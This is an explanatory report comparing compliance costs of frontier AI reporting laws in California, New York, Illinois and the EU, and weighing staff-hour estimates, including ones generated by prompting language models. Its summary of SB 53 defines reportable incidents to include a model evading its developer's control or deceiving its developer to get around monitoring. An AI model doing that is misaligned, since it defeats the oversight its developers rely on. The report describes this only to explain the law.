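# Compliance costs of frontier AI reporting laws and their effect on innovation

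## What the laws require and why their cost is disputed

Frontier AI reporting laws require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage severe risks, describe each new model when they release it, and report serious incidents to the authorities. California passed the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with very similar laws. The European Union regulates many of the same companies through its AI Act and an accompanying Code of Practice.

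The laws cover few companies, and those are mostly rich, yet people have argued fiercely over the cost. This is partly because "cost" can mean several different things, and partly because people often name one kind of law when their objection is to another.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 followed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

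*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduced in the legislation database AGORA, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training, including later fine-tuning, takes more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year are classed as large frontier developers and must do most of the compliance work.

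Nearly everything in the law depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias, privacy or copyright, so the required documents are much narrower than the phrase "AI safety" might suggest.

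A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, post it on its website and comply with it. The framework covers ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations the developer then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its own models inside the company. SB 53 doesn't set these thresholds or prescribe the mitigations. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025, developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

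Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. For a developer below the revenue threshold, the report is little more than a form listing its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and output types, its intended uses, and restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Many developers already publish a "system card" or "model card" at launch, which describes a model and its safety tests, and a card containing the required information satisfies the law. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they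 removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

Other filings go to the state and stay out of public records. A large frontier developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

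Four events count as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to model weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

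Under this definition, a theft of weights that hurts nobody does not by itself require a report. The report is also short, covering only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. Most of the cost of this requirement therefore probably comes from monitoring for incidents and judging which ones qualify, rather than from writing the reports.

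SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, and it must tell them their rights. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who raised the concern every month, and brief officers and directors every quarter. An employee who sues successfully can recover attorney's fees.

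Under SB 53, only the state Attorney General can seek civil fines, only from large frontier developers, and only up to $1 million per violation. The statute does not define how to count violations, so the maximum fine for a long-running failure is uncertain. Developers can be fined for missing documents, unreported incidents, materially false statements and failing to follow their own frameworks. The last of these takes SB 53 beyond paperwork, because it lets the state enforce a developer's voluntary safety policy.

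### How New York, Illinois and the EU differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act exists in two versions, and many descriptions still follow the superseded one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that brought the act into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Even specialists have confused the two versions. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, says New York's act has a $100 million test for computing costs and a 100-person threshold for catastrophic harm. Neither is in the replacement text (New York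 State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

That text copies most of SB 53 word for word, and the differences mostly add work. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and the deadline for incident reports is shorter. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement naming their owners, offices and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of the state office that supervises them. They can submit internal-use summaries less often than quarterly only if that office agrees. The office may also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, a power that California's agency lacks, so nobody can yet say how much paperwork New York will require. But unlike SB 53, the act has no whistleblower section, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, notes in *Toward a Federal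 Framework*.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The law adopts California's whistleblower rules and New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It requires an annual disclosure statement, and large frontier developers must supply their risk summaries in machine-readable form. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires.

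The EU's AI Act sets the binding duties, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing reduces a company's administrative burden compared with proving compliance by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, but xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

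That chapter, available in English as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk." The AI Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

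A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework and, for each model, a Model Report. It must finalize the Framework at least two weeks before launch. The Model Report is due by launch, though a company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version. The company sends both documents to the Commission's AI Office, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. It publishes a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which is nearly the reverse of California's arrangement. A company generally has to update the Model Reports for its most capable models every six months. It must also report a much wider range of incidents than the American laws require, including serious cybersecurity breaches and infringements of fundamental rights even when nobody is injured. The final incident report must include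 a root cause analysis.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Signatories with systemic-risk models (presumed above 10^25 operations) |
| Framework | Public; yearly review; large developers only | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California, plus yearly outside audit | Full text to AI Office; public summary where necessary |
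| Report on each new model | Public; risk summaries from large developers | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Full text to AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Other regular filings | Quarterly internal-use summary | Quarterly summary; disclosure statement every two years; share of office's costs | Quarterly summary; yearly disclosure statement; fees | Model Report update every six months for top models |
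| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Under the AI Act: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 |

For models on the EU market before August 2025, companies have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

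The fines differ greatly in size. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the EU ceiling, which is €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. The two American figures in the table would be negligible to such a company, at least for a single violation.

### Reporting duties compared with licenses, tests and bans

None of these regimes requires a license, which is an official's permission that a company must get before it acts. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a current disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs. But the statement only lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither statute provides for an official to evaluate the model. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any money owed.

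A testing mandate requires companies to run specified checks, and a ban forbids certain models or releases. SB 1047 would have gone beyond disclosure by requiring developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. An early draft of SB 53 would have required them only to disclose whether they had that ability, and a California State Assembly committee analysis of July 2025 called the provision "a disclosure requirement only." According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), New York's original RAISE bill would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. The 2026 amendment repealed that text, so objections to RAISE from 2025 may apply only to the earlier version.

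The EU Code requires more than reporting. Signatories must evaluate their models, judge the systemic risks against criteria they have set out in advance, and go ahead only if those risks are acceptable. The Commission's enforcement powers, which back the Code, began on August 2, 2026. They include demanding access to a model for evaluation and ordering corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If European rules prove expensive, much of the expense may come from testing and mitigation rather than reporting.

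### What counts as a cost

Compliance cost is everything a company gives up to obey a rule. Suppose a developer assigns three people to its framework for a month, pays an outside lawyer $40,000 to check it, and launches a model four days late because one summary is unfinished. The compliance cost includes the salaries, the legal fee and the four days of lost sales, even though the lost sales don't appear on any invoice.

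Incremental cost is the cost a company bears only because of the rule. If a developer was going to spend 500 hours on a system card anyway, and the law adds 20 hours, the incremental cost is 20 hours. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins applies this reasoning to developers that already comply in California and New York, telling them to expect no significant new spending under the Illinois law for more than a year. This judgment carries some weight because law firms sell compliance work and have little reason to understate how much is needed.

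A fixed cost is the same for a company of any size. A $1 million compliance program is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.002% for one that earns $50 billion.

One person can correctly say that a system card takes 520 hours and another that the law added 20 hours to it, but only the 20 hours measure the law's effect.

### The two positions

Critics argue that compliance costs more than the laws' supporters admit and does little to improve safety. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, writes in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* that advocates of AI safety laws "tend to downplay compliance costs" and that RAISE risks putting compliance ahead of safety outcomes. Rinehart asked AI language models to estimate the work required under the act's first version, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to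 2,810 hours, roughly the work of one full-time employee. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues more broadly in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, require "complex, costly administrative processes that don't meaningfully improve safety" and burden small developers with no ties to those states. The firm also backs the American Innovators Network, which signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The Trump administration also considers state AI laws burdensome and wants federal law to displace them.

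Defenders answer that the largest developers already do most of what the laws require. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, and a California Legislature bill analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as its sponsors. The bill's findings describe publishing a framework as an established "industry best practice" among the major developers and state the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." The argument for the law comes largely from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned around the time of the SB 1047 veto. The report endorses no particular bill but recommends a "trust but verify" approach in which companies disclose their practices and outsiders can check them. A follow-up by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, *Trust but Verify* (2026), presents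 SB 53 as a way for governments to gather evidence about AI risks while the companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own safeguards.

The defenders' argument does not show that the laws cost nothing. The finding that the major developers publish frameworks comes with the caveat that "not all developers" report consistently or sufficiently. If a law changes how a company that falls short reports, it must cost that company something. Bommasani and colleagues also concede part of the critics' case when they call harmonization between states "critical to reducing compliance burdens on developers."

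The critics' larger estimates also need careful reading. Rinehart's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* describes a burden in the billions of dollars across the economy, but it deals with AI legislation in general. One of its test cases is a set of new provisions under California's consumer privacy act, which covers thousands of ordinary businesses. Such a broad estimate is little guide to the cost of a law that covers a handful of frontier developers.

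Reporting duties could still slow innovation, and they could do so through several channels:

- Staff time: researchers and managers who draft, check and update documents are not building models during those hours.
- Legal exposure: once a sentence in a safety policy can lead to a fine, lawyers vet it, and a company may decide to promise or test less.
- Delay: a model may wait for its transparency report, since the report must be out by the time of release.
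- Disclosure to rivals: a competitor may learn something useful from a published framework or risk summary. Economists call the resulting loss a proprietary cost.
- Fixed costs: a program that a giant barely notices may strain a company that has just crossed a threshold.
- Overlapping laws: four sets of forms, deadlines and definitions may cost more than one, even where the substance is the same.
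- Audits: Illinois adds an outside examiner's fees, and the staff hours needed to answer the examiner's questions.
- Lost investment: founders and investors may put their money elsewhere, or never start, because they expect the burden to grow.

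## Staff time: how the hours are estimated and what they cost

Employees' time is the part of compliance cost that people most often try to put a number on. Critics and defenders of reporting duties both use some version of the same sum:

cost = (hours per report − hours the company would have spent anyway) × hourly wage × reports per year

Suppose a developer spends 80 hours on each quarterly summary of the risks from using its own models and pays its staff $200 an hour. The gross cost is 80 × $200 × 4, or $64,000 a year. If the safety team would have spent 60 of those 80 hours briefing the company's managers anyway, the law adds 20 hours to each summary, and the incremental cost is $16,000 a year.

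The arithmetic is trivial, but someone has to supply the numbers, and each of them is harder to find than it looks.

Estimating staff time in hours per report works well enough for quarterly summaries but poorly for incident reporting, because a company that files no incident reports all year still pays people to watch for incidents and decide which ones qualify. A frontier AI framework takes longer to write than to review, so the more careful estimates count the first year separately from later years.

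The wage depends on who does the work. Rinehart's March 2025 article for AEI describes a cost study that California commissioned for new consumer privacy rules. The study used $56.40 an hour for risk assessments, the simple average of $25.91 for office staff, $42.67 for compliance officers and $100.61 for lawyers. A frontier developer couldn't write a catastrophic risk summary with that team, because the substance has to come from the researchers who ran the tests. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from an AI policy nonprofit, took its top salary from an Anthropic job advertisement for such a researcher, which offered €424,906 a year, or about €212 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. Rinehart also tried contractors' market rates, which ran from $148 an hour for a cybersecurity consultant to $395 for a front-end engineer. For the same number of hours, using $395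 instead of $56.40 makes the cost estimate seven times as high.

Even a realistic wage can understate the cost of staff time. It leaves out benefits and overheads. The company also loses more than the wage when a researcher writes a report instead of doing research that the company expected to be worth more than the wage.

### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

The closest thing to an official US estimate for frontier developers comes from a proposed federal rule. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, proposed requiring developers to report to it every quarter. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had required the department to collect the information. BIS based its legal authority on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national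 defense.

The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), covered any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The three states later chose the same computing threshold. The proposal also covered owners of very large computing clusters, whom the state laws do not cover.

A company would begin by emailing BIS a notice of its plans for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions had to cover:

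- training activities, and the physical and digital security around them;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response;
- other matters of safety, reliability or national security.

A company would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond if BIS asked for clarification. A company with nothing more to report would still have to confirm that each quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

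BIS estimated that the work would total 5,000 hours a year "aggregated across all new respondents" and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It did not break the hours down by task, name a wage or convert the hours to dollars. It planned to run the survey under an existing paperwork approval for its industry studies, and judged that the extra hours did not require changing that approval's cost estimates. Outsiders can't check the figure because they can't tell how much engineering or legal work BIS assumed.

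Commenters on the proposal divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies and got 333 hours each, or about 83 a quarter. Rinehart has since called 333 the official estimate, although BIS never published that figure. An average of 333 hours is the lowest that fits the bureau's numbers. With ten companies the average would be 500 hours, and with five it would be 1,000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) mistakenly read the proposal as implying "a maximum of 333 hours" per company.

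The Chamber's main objection, a better one, was that BIS had underestimated the work. After surveying its members, it concluded that a single report would draw on many teams: those that run computing infrastructure, build models, evaluate and attack them, and forecast customers' demand for computing, as well as the lawyers who advise all of them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wrote that the estimate "vastly underestimates the time and resource intensity involved." The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) called quarterly reporting "considerably more time-intensive than estimated" and worried about its effect on start-ups.

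All three associations wanted fewer reports. The Chamber asked for one a year, and the other two asked for one or two. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions, and a short confirmation in place of a full report when nothing had changed. Under the formula, cutting four reports a year to one removes up to three-quarters of the cost, though a yearly report would probably take longer to write than a quarterly one.

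The point about coordination is believable. If 40 people each contribute an hour, the work takes more than 40 hours in total, because somebody has to chase them, reconcile their answers and get the result approved. But the associations that called the official figure far too low didn't give numbers of their own. BIS had already sent a mandatory survey on these subjects to developers in January 2024, so the companies that answered it must have had some idea how long it took, though they may have had good reasons to keep that private. The comments are a reason to think that 333 hours is too few, but they don't help anyone choose between 500 and 5,000.

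SIIA's concern about start-ups is weaker, because BIS described every company above the thresholds as "well-resourced" and noted that small firms don't typically have access to that much computing power.

According to Rinehart, Peko Wan, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, told the trade publication PYMNTS that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. At $200 an hour, this would be roughly 2,850 to 4,080 hours. The estimate deserves little weight because Rinehart repeats it without showing how it was calculated, and Pundi X's business is not training frontier models.

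Nobody had the chance to compare the 5,000-hour estimate with actual time sheets. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the executive order behind the proposal "now-repealed," and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule.

The estimate is also an imperfect guide to the state laws. Companies would have answered BIS in confidence, but frameworks and transparency reports are published online, so company lawyers will want to review every line. On the other hand, BIS could ask any question about safety and national security, and it also wanted information about future plans and computing clusters. Hundreds of hours per company per year is a fair first guess, but the evidence doesn't support anything more precise.

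### Language models as compliance officers

Rinehart distrusts official estimates, so in March 2025 he used three AI language models to produce his own. He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a company subject to the Commerce rule and asked how many hours the company would need to comply. The estimates for the first year were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude.

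Only Claude's answer in the Commerce test was far above 333. One other answer was slightly above it, and one was below. Rinehart concluded from this test and two similar ones on California's privacy rules that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs than the official sources," which the Commerce results do not show. In June Rinehart described the same work more cautiously, writing that the models "often projected similar figures to the baseline, but with higher ongoing costs."

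The 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year of New York's RAISE Act come from the June article, also for AEI. Rinehart gave the models the bill as it then stood, and they also estimated 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year.

Such answers are weak evidence. No company had yet complied with either measure, so there was no record of the hours for a language model to look up. A model asked for a total has to list plausible tasks, attach a plausible number of hours to each and add them up. Its answer for the Commerce rule may also draw on the published official figure of 5,000 hours, in which case it is not an independent estimate.

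The estimates also depend heavily on the model used. Claude's figure for the Commerce rule was four times ChatGPT's. For the risk assessments under California's privacy rules, the official study estimated 120 hours in the first year. ChatGPT's estimate was 90 to 250 hours, while Claude's and Grok's were 400 to 580. Rinehart took the wide range for RAISE as a sign of "just how unpredictable this legislation could prove in practice," but it could equally be a sign that the method doesn't measure anything.

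One could tell these explanations apart by asking the models about an old rule for which companies had recorded their actual hours, but Rinehart did not try this. The idea of simulating people came from Park and colleagues (2024), who used interviews to simulate 1,052 real people and measured how well the simulations reproduced their attitudes and behavior. Rinehart's simulated compliance officers were not based on interviews, and there were no real officers' answers to compare with theirs.

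His question to the models was also about the hours needed to comply, which is the gross figure. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, had argued that it "will not require many changes" to what most AI companies were already doing. An estimate of 2,810 gross hours can't show whether Bores was right, because it doesn't separate the hours companies would have spent anyway from those the law adds.

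Finally, the bill changed after June 2025, when its text included regular third-party audits, mandatory testing procedures, whistleblower protection and a duty not to release "unreasonably" risky models. The 2026 replacement, as published by the New York State Senate, contains none of these. It does require other paperwork, but Rinehart's models were not given that version. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so a total that includes audit hours may now fit Illinois better than New York.

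Rinehart acknowledges much of this, calling the March estimates "heroic" and a "gut check." The 2,810-hour figure is still useful in one way, because it comes from a critic who believes that advocates play down the cost, not from a defender of the law trying to make it look cheap.

### The Future Society's estimate for Europe

In a December 2023 memo, written during the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which it called the most "heavy-handed" version then under discussion. The estimates range from 0.07% of the investment in the largest models, those trained with 10^26 operations, to 1.34% for models trained with 10^24 operations.

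The Future Society knew of no model trained with 10^26 operations at the time, so its cost estimate for such a model, the case that matters most for the state laws, was a projection.

| Item | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | Five extra staff for 5.33 months | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | About €216,000 each time; 1.9 evaluations expected | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | About €30,000 for documents and €330,000 for the management system | €360,000 |
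| Total | | €1,414,243 |

To estimate the cost of internal evaluation, The Future Society started with a smaller model, trained with 10^24 FLOP. It assumed that three operations and legal officers, paid €200,000 a year each, and two researchers, paid €424,906 each, would work on the evaluation for three months. Their pay for that period comes to about €362,500. It then assumed that the evaluation takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in computing. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is two tenfold increases larger, so the time rises from three months to four and then to 5.33, and the cost rises to €644,042.

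In the estimate for external evaluation, an outside expert charges $3,000 a day and works ten days a month for three months. One and a half of the developer's own staff support the expert throughout, and the evaluating firm adds €30,000 for its other costs. The total is about €216,000 per evaluation. The Future Society assumed that a model this large has a 90% chance of failing its first evaluation and always passes the second, so the developer would pay for 1.9 evaluations on average.

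The figure for documents and quality management comes from the European Commission's 2021 assessment of high-risk AI systems, which are a different class of products. The figure does not change with model size.

Against the total of €1.41 million, The Future Society set an investment of €1,992,524,559. Dividing one by the other gives 0.07%.

The compliance cost estimate looks high, since it assumes San Francisco salaries, a 90% failure rate and a five-person team on top of the company's existing testers. The percentage is tiny because the investment includes the full purchase price of chips and other hardware, about €1.94 billion of the €1.99 billion total. The Future Society charged all of it to a single model, arguing that capital is the real bottleneck because developers must buy the hardware before they can train anything. But the same chips can train other models later. If a company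 spread the hardware cost over four models, compliance would cost about 0.26% of the investment in each. It would cost 3.4% of the €41 million that the memo allows for a year's labor.

None of these percentages is alarming, but the range from 0.07% to 3.4% shows how much the result depends on what the estimator chooses to divide by. The Future Society also had a stake in the result, which it used to recommend stricter requirements than those being negotiated.

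The memo, though written by a defender of regulation, assumes nearly 5,900 hours of employees' time for one model, twice the highest figure that Rinehart, a critic, gives for a whole year. Five people working for 5.33 months account for about 4,440 of those hours, and the staff who support the outside evaluators account for about 1,430. The two estimates cover different laws, so the gap doesn't show who is right, but it suggests that the two sides disagree less about the hours than about whether a sum of this size matters to a company that spends billions.

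Most of The Future Society's cost estimate is also for work other than reporting. About three-quarters of it is for the model evaluations that Article 28b would have required of developers. SB 53 and similar laws instead require large developers to describe the assessments they carry out under frameworks they write themselves. The item closest to a reporting duty is the technical documentation, estimated at €20,000 to €30,000.

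The memo is out of date because the EU adopted a different text and developers' budgets have changed greatly since 2023. It is still useful because it includes its calculations, so anyone with newer numbers can redo them.

### What the states have counted

The dollar figures in the fiscal analyses of SB 53 are estimates of what California will pay, not what developers will pay. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and some outside consultants. This forecast looks out of date because it includes setting up the system for reporting incidents and reviewing the reports, jobs that the final bill gave to the Office of Emergency Services.

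The legislature had only qualitative descriptions of developers' costs. The Assembly's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), reproduces letters from the bill's supporters and from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed it. Supporters called the requirements on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing." Chamber of Progress objected that the bill demanded "an impractical level of detailed planning" and would place a "heavy administrative burden" on start-ups. Neither letter included an estimate of hours. Chamber of Progress seems to have been partly addressing an earlier draft, since the group objects to a $100 million threshold for computing costs that is not in the final bill. The final bill doesn't require a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue to write a framework.

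New York and Illinois pass the state's costs on to developers. New York's Department of Financial Services will charge large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of everything it spends on administering the act, including indirect costs. The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, which predates the signed act, provides for a similar fee based on the agency's estimated costs for the current year plus any shortfall from earlier years. Neither text sets an amount or a cap.

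California's forecast of $2 million a year gives a rough sense of scale. If New York's office cost the same and eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay $250,000. The same arrangement in Illinois would bring each company's total to $500,000. These numbers are guesses, and so is the equal split, because neither text specifies what the shares should be proportional to. If they were based on revenue, smaller developers would pay much less. Still, the fees could be about as large as the cost of the paperwork. No company would pay them voluntarily, so the whole fee is incremental, whereas much of the staff time may not be.

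A more ambitious regulator would cost more. In January 2026, California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, examined a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees, assessments and penalties. If the commission cost $40 million a year and eight companies split that equally, each would pay $5 million. SB 53 creates no such commission, so these figures don't estimate the cost of a reporting law.

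### Which way such estimates err

Officials often underestimate or overestimate the burden of paperwork. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 official estimates, and Rinehart's March article summarizes the results. Agencies had not converted burden hours into dollars in 76 cases, and BIS later left out the same conversion in its own proposal. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies' internal reviews had missed significant errors.

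Rinehart also reports that agencies often rely on the personal judgment of individual analysts and have little process for checking an estimate once companies start filing. Errors therefore persist, but these findings don't show whether an estimate not yet tested against actual filings is too high or too low, and they don't support a general rule that official hours are too low.

The best-known study of the wider question, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000) by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compared cost forecasts for 28 regulations with later assessments of their actual costs. Here, however, the forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. For rules from the main federal environmental and workplace safety agencies, forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were more accurate.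 They were often right, and when wrong they were too high about as often as too low.

Much of the overestimation came from misjudging how much a rule would change what companies did. Forecasters had trouble working out what companies would have done without the rule, and some companies did not fully comply. The first problem can also affect estimates for frontier AI laws. An estimator may have the right number of hours for a system card but still overstate the law's cost by forgetting that the developer would have published one anyway.

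The ratio of 14 to three still can't be used to correct estimates for AI. Companies that must cut pollution sometimes find a cheaper technology once they start looking. A risk summary offers less room for such savings, although a second summary usually takes less time than the first. For frontier developers, the most likely errors push the estimate in opposite directions. An official who counts only drafting time will underestimate the hours by leaving out the meetings and approvals that the trade associations complained about. Anyone who then attributes all the hours to the law will overestimate its cost.

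### What 2,810 hours would cost

The estimates below for American measures are based on an assumed wage of $200 an hour, which is close to The Future Society's top salary.

| Estimate | Hours per company per year | Cost at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, 15 companies | 333 | $66,600 |
| Commerce rule, five companies | 1,000 | $200,000 |
| Language models on the Commerce rule, first year | 280 to 1,140 | $56,000 to $228,000 |
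| Language models on RAISE (June 2025 text), first year | 1,070 to 2,810 | $214,000 to $562,000 |
| Language models on RAISE (June 2025 text), later years | 280 to 1,600 | $56,000 to $320,000 |

The highest figure is $562,000, for 2,810 hours at $200 an hour. The same hours would cost about $158,000 at California's blended wage of $56.40 and about $1.1 million at the contractor's rate of $395. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $562,000 is roughly 0.1%.

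Even if the true number of hours were ten times higher than estimated, staff time would cost $5.6 million, or around 0.3% of the investment that The Future Society expected a single 10^26 model to require. For staff time alone to make these laws a serious drag on large developers, the estimate would have to be wrong by much more than any error the trade associations have put a figure on.

Critics could make a better argument, that who does the work matters more than what they are paid. A developer can hire another compliance officer to format documents and track deadlines without disrupting its research, but people who know how to test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon are harder to hire. If most of the 2,810 hours fell on a few such people, the company would lose more than a year of their scarce time, and $562,000 would be a poor measure of the loss. None of the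 estimates divides the hours finely enough to show whether this would happen.

The total also doesn't subtract work the developer would have done without the law. If that work took 2,000 of the 2,810 hours, the incremental cost would be 810 hours, or $162,000. The Future Society tried to exclude such work by counting only staff it assumed to be additional. BIS and Rinehart did not try, although this deduction may be the largest number in the calculation for companies that already publish frameworks and system cards.

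## From voluntary practice to legal duty

Defenders of reporting laws argue that the laws cost large developers almost nothing, because these developers published safety frameworks and system cards before any law required them. This argument assumes that the earlier documents covered roughly what the laws require, and that a document costs about as much to produce when a state can enforce it as when nobody can.

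### What developers published voluntarily

At least 12 AI companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them that year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The frameworks dealt mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behavior by models. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers largely the same risks, so companies with frameworks could build on them to comply. But the practice was new, and companies had been inconsistent in keeping earlier promises. Research cited in the update found that they did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights, which is one of the ten subjects California now requires a framework to cover.

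The most direct test of the defenders' argument comes from Europe. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 16 commitments in the safety and security section of the EU Code's third draft. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure in those commitments, and for most measures they found passages from at least five companies.

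Most of the draft's measures therefore had some precedent. But five companies out of more than a dozen is less than half, and for a minority of the measures the researchers found fewer than five. A relevant passage also doesn't show that a company was doing enough, and the researchers warn against treating their matches as a sign of legal compliance. Their work is good evidence against the claim that the Code's measures are unprecedented, but much weaker evidence that companies could comply without extra effort.

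*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same people, shows the gaps more clearly. It scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored near zero for looking for risks not yet identified, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

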